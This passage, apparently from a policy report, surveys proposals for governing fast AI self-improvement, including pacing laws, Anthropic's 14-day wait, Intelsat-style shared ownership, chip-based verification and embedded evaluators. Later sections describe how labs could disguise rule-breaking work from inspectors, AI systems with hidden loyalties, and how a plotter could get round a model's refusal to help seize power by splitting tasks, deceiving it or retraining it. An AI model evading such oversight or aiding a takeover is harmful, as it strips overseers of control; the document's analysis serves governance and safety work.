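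Some signatories have bargaining power even though they lack a frontier laboratory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies their mirrors. Refusing to sell or service these machines would be a form of the economic denial that Sytsma simulated. It would slow the production of new chips but leave a leader with all the chips it already had, so to be effective it would have to begin well before a fast self-improvement loop did. The Netherlands would also risk its relationship with the United States, on which it depends for defence.

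*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' side had some authority over the model, and they did not have to decide what to do if a foreign laboratory or its government refused to cooperate.

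Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear-armed state with weak AI laboratories, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not remove that motive, because Russia could fear two states with superintelligence as much as one.

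## Governance proposals and how far each has been tested

By early December 2026, most proposals for governing a strong self-improvement loop had not been put into practice. California and the European Union had laws that covered small parts of the problem, and Anthropic was testing a few limits on itself.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several competing laboratories | Current practice |
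| One national project | Paper only |
| An international body that owns the technology | Paper only for AI, tested for satellites |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next one | Practice at Anthropic (14 days), proposed as law (60 to 90 days) |
| A verified pause by all leading laboratories | Conditional offer from Anthropic |
| Immediate limits on recursive self-improvement | Demand from campaigners |
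| Chips that record the training they do | Paper only at frontier scale |
| Reports on the risks of internal deployment | Law in California |
| Outside audits and a board safety committee | Voluntary accord among six companies |
| Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory | Trial at Anthropic |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California and the European Union |
| Access to the strongest systems for several branches of government | Paper only |
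| AI that refuses to help anyone seize power | Practice at Anthropic |

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought weighed the case for merging the West's leading laboratories. A merger would stop the laboratories from racing one another, and pooling their chips could lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for safety work. But China might see a single national project as a bid for dominance and speed up its own work, so Davidson and Hadshar couldn't tell whether a merger would reduce racing overall.

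They were also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer buildings and people to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies, but rival states would try harder to break into it. A government could also help several companies protect their model weights without merging them.

It was clearer that a merger would concentrate power. When several laboratories compete, customers can switch suppliers, and a laboratory that misuses its AI faces rivals with similarly strong systems. A merged project would face neither restraint. Davidson and Hadshar leaned against a merger mainly for this reason, though without much confidence.

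Competing laboratories can't easily agree to slow down, because companies that jointly limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Keeping several laboratories therefore still involves the state, which would oversee their coordination rather than own them.

Some people who want an American-led coalition to win the AI race expect it to share the benefits afterwards. Once clearly ahead, it would offer its rivals peace and access to the technology if they accepted limits on their own AI. Amadori and colleagues point out that supporters of this plan don't confidently predict that the democracies would win. It is also unclear whether the winning state would stay stable at home. Its rivals would have to trust it to keep its promise, because they could no longer enforce it.

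### Intelsat as a model

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Hadshar use Intelsat as a precedent for shared ownership. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar chose it over the Manhattan Project because satellites, like AI, had mainly commercial uses but also mattered to national security.

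Eleven countries signed the first Intelsat agreement in 1964. Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created two years earlier, managed the satellite system and held 61% of the votes, but it needed the support of partners holding another 12.5% to pass important decisions. By 1969 the satellites covered the globe. A permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's votes to its use of the system and capped them at 40%, so the United States lost its majority. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation.

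An AI version might let an American laboratory build the models while allied governments paid part of the cost in exchange for votes and access. This could reduce racing among the members and bring in countries that matter to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands. China would probably stay outside, as the Soviet Union did, and might race harder against a larger bloc.

Giving every member a copy of the weights could weaken security. The organisation could instead keep the weights in a few data centres and split the access keys, so that several governments had to approve any change of use. That would stop one member from quietly redirecting the research. But the country that hosted the data centres could seize them, and the other members' votes wouldn't physically prevent it.

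The United States accepted partners in Intelsat in 1964 because a global telephone network is of little use without ground stations and customers in other countries. A laboratory with a strong self-improvement loop might need foreign partners much less, especially if it already had its chips. Intelsat also took nine years to move from its first agreement to its permanent one, so governments would have to start well before a loop became fast. Intelsat shows that a leading country may give up formal control of a valuable technology, but its satellites never gave the United States a chance to dominate its partners.

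### Proposals to slow the loop

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the 1,224 signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

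Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes. He describes pacing as not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, or at least not one that nobody can turn off.

The letter called for a joint mechanism because a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a growing consensus among American developers. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, makes a more specific suggestion in *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, may build AI above a specified level of capability. The group's earlier plan put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks starting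 with domestic regulation may be better.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what triggers a pause and what ends it. Anthropic could stop alone immediately, but it argued that this would mostly change which developer led. Since nobody has built the verification system this offer requires, it doesn't yet bind the company to anything.

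That week, OpenAI said that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its position differs from Anthropic's but is compatible with it, because a government could set the conditions under which Anthropic had offered to pause.

Amodei's own proposals grew stricter during the year. In June, Amodei wanted mandatory tests for four kinds of risk, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei called for evaluators inside laboratories, joint limits among democracies, and talks with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a law in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

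- **Risk assessments** whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as at release.
- **Testing** by the government or licensed companies, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators**, outsiders with the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit**, meaning a wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one.
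- **Capability thresholds** that a developer may cross only if safety and security have kept up.

Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the speed limit. A fixed wait slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. If a laboratory takes six months to develop each model, a 90-day wait lengthens each cycle by at most half. If automated research cuts development to one month, the same wait makes each cycle about four times as long.

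The table shows the most generations a laboratory could complete in a year if development itself took no time. The last column assumes each generation doubles software quality.

| Wait | Generations in a year | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

Real progress would run into other limits long before reaching 67 million-fold, but the comparison shows why the length of the wait matters. Progress could also exceed the figures for 60 and 90 days. Older models could continue research during the wait, which might make each generation a larger improvement. A laboratory could also release a series of slightly better models internally, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

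Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait has an exception for safety and security research, which is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made ChatGPT possible. An honest researcher could therefore use a new model for safety work during the wait and still speed up the development of its successor.

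Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. That may protect the public, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using a new model in its own research after 14 days. A long enough pause would leave outsiders further behind the company's in-house models. Unlike a pause on research use, a pause on releases alone can therefore increase the concentration of power.

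The Future of Life Institute wants immediate limits. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, September 2026) called on countries to make companies limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, as the UN human rights chief had urged. It also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. The institute's open letter of October 2025 went further, seeking a ban on developing superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety reported soon afterwards that it had more than 50,000 signatures. No government with a frontier laboratory has adopted either demand.

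### Objections and replies

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often to keep out competitors. Evaluators, audits and secure data centres cost a leading company a smaller share of its income than they cost one that is catching up. A waiting period that applies to every company equally would also tend to preserve their current ranking. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

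Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small developers. But a newcomer would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. Congress would guard against this better by setting the thresholds with advice from companies that disagree with Anthropic. Brakel worries about a different kind of favour, a law that allows inspectors but shields companies from liability when their systems do harm.

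Critics also accuse Anthropic of racing towards the danger it describes. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The organisers pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the June offer came only days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Sceptics in the article suspect that such warnings are partly a business strategy.

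Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety measure, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the measure. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei thinks stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian states, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

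The account of recruitment is plausible, but it comes from the person whose strategy it defends. A fairer test would be whether OpenAI or Google adopts its own waiting period. The six-week delay is some evidence of good faith, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It may not have hurt Anthropic much with investors, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

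A slowdown in the United States alone would also shrink its lead over China. If the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind, two 90-day waits in a year could use up much or all of that lead, although laboratories would recover some of the time by doing research with older models. Amodei therefore wants to combine the speed limit with tighter export controls and talks with Beijing. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could prevent a misunderstanding, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other's laboratories were moving.

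Congress has passed none of these proposals. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What an inspector could see

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to monitor because they need tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. An Nvidia H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could find a site that size from satellite images, electricity contracts and chip sales.

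They would then need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the weights it is training.
2. The developer later gives inspectors its records of the training run.
3. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that the results match the fingerprints.
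4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up an unmonitored stock.

The last step would already be difficult, because chips smuggled into China would leave large gaps in a new register. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would use about 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. It couldn't train a frontier model quickly, but it could run a stolen one and do useful research with it.

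Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, but cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can develop ways to check on each other. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors were looking for objects too large to carry out unnoticed, whereas a better training algorithm is small enough to email. Goldstein calls what Anthropic has in mind an "extremely complex process" of arms control.

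A limit on research use would be harder to check than a limit on training. Many experiments are far smaller than a final training run. From outside, an AI agent improving a training algorithm looks much like one writing software for a customer, because both use the same chips and similar amounts of power. To tell them apart, an inspector has to read their instructions and results, which include the laboratory's most valuable secrets.

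Suppose 1% of the jobs on a laboratory's computers break the rules, and an inspector examines 300 jobs at random. If the inspector recognises every violation, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the laboratory disguises the work so well that the inspector recognises only one violation in ten, the chance falls to about 26%. More inspections would help, but only on machines the inspector knows about. An AI system could read every job and report only the violations, which would protect trade secrets. Rivals would then have to agree on who builds that system and how to test it for hidden loyalties.

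Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development. People with an employee's access can ask researchers what an experiment is for and notice when the answer makes no sense. Such access is plausible among American companies. It is much less plausible for Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic or American evaluators inside a Chinese state project, so an international agreement would probably have to begin with limits on chips and large training runs.

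### Checks inside a laboratory or state project

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal deployment. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. The public can't demand to see these summaries. The act covers risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes its developer's control, but it doesn't mention people using AI to seize power. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, with revenue of $65 billion a year.

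Test results are also of limited use if nobody can act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would test each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, so an agency with too few staff would provide little protection. The institute also questioned a plan to rely on a new industry of private assessors, since government testers might be faster and more independent with only about five frontier laboratories to cover. Amodei's November outline is stronger on enforcement because its testers could stop internal training as well as a release.

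For now the federal government relies on a voluntary accord, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

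The accord could help directors learn about a problem that executives would rather hide. But it doesn't give the auditor power to stop anything or require a company to publish the findings. At a company where one person dominates the board, the committee may not be independent in practice.

Resident evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits occasionally. Anthropic committed to using them in September and has since begun working with some. They are meant to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Given that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, the trial's value depends heavily on what residents may publish and whether Anthropic can remove them.

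Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. That system has a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. An evaluator at an AI laboratory would need the authority to order a halt, or quick access to an official who had it. If a self-improvement loop doubled software quality every month, even a few weeks of correspondence would be too slow.

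Whistleblower laws protect staff who report what evaluators miss. California's act forbids developers from punishing employees who disclose a serious danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report one. It covers only employees whose work includes managing critical safety risks, so an accountant who discovered a plot would have to rely on more general laws. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026.

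Secrecy agreements can discourage staff from speaking out even when the law protects whistleblowers. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one, and OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. Whistleblower protections also become less useful as AI replaces the staff who could report misconduct.

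A state project would need different checks, since the government would own the laboratory and could classify its work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve important government AI systems, much as the Senate approves senior officials. It argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they have values of their own, and AI systems might not. This is only a proposal, and rapid self-improvement would make it hard to apply, because Congress might spend three months approving a system that the project had already replaced twice.

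Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest sharing the strongest systems among several independent institutions. If courts, legislators and auditors had AI as good as the president's or the chief executive's, they would be more likely to spot hidden loyalties or a misleading report. Anthropic has offered the government early access to new models, but that mainly strengthens the executive branch. Wider access also creates more places where someone could steal or misuse a system. Institutions could reduce that risk by using the model on the laboratory's machines without receiving the weights, as long as the laboratory couldn't read or alter their work.

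AI systems could also refuse to take part in a takeover. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, forbids it to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In principle, this restores a check that is lost when automation replaces workers who might have refused.

A plotter could get around the refusal by dividing the plan into harmless-looking tasks, or by persuading the model that an unlawful order was legitimate. Anthropic says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anyone who controls the weights and the training process could train the refusal out of the model.

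Evaluators could test for the first two failures by staging realistic plots, including some in which the orders appear to come from the chief executive or the president. To catch a retrained model, they would have to compare the fingerprint of the weights they tested with that of the weights running on the laboratory's machines. The comparison takes little time or computing power, but it works only if the evaluators have access to every machine.
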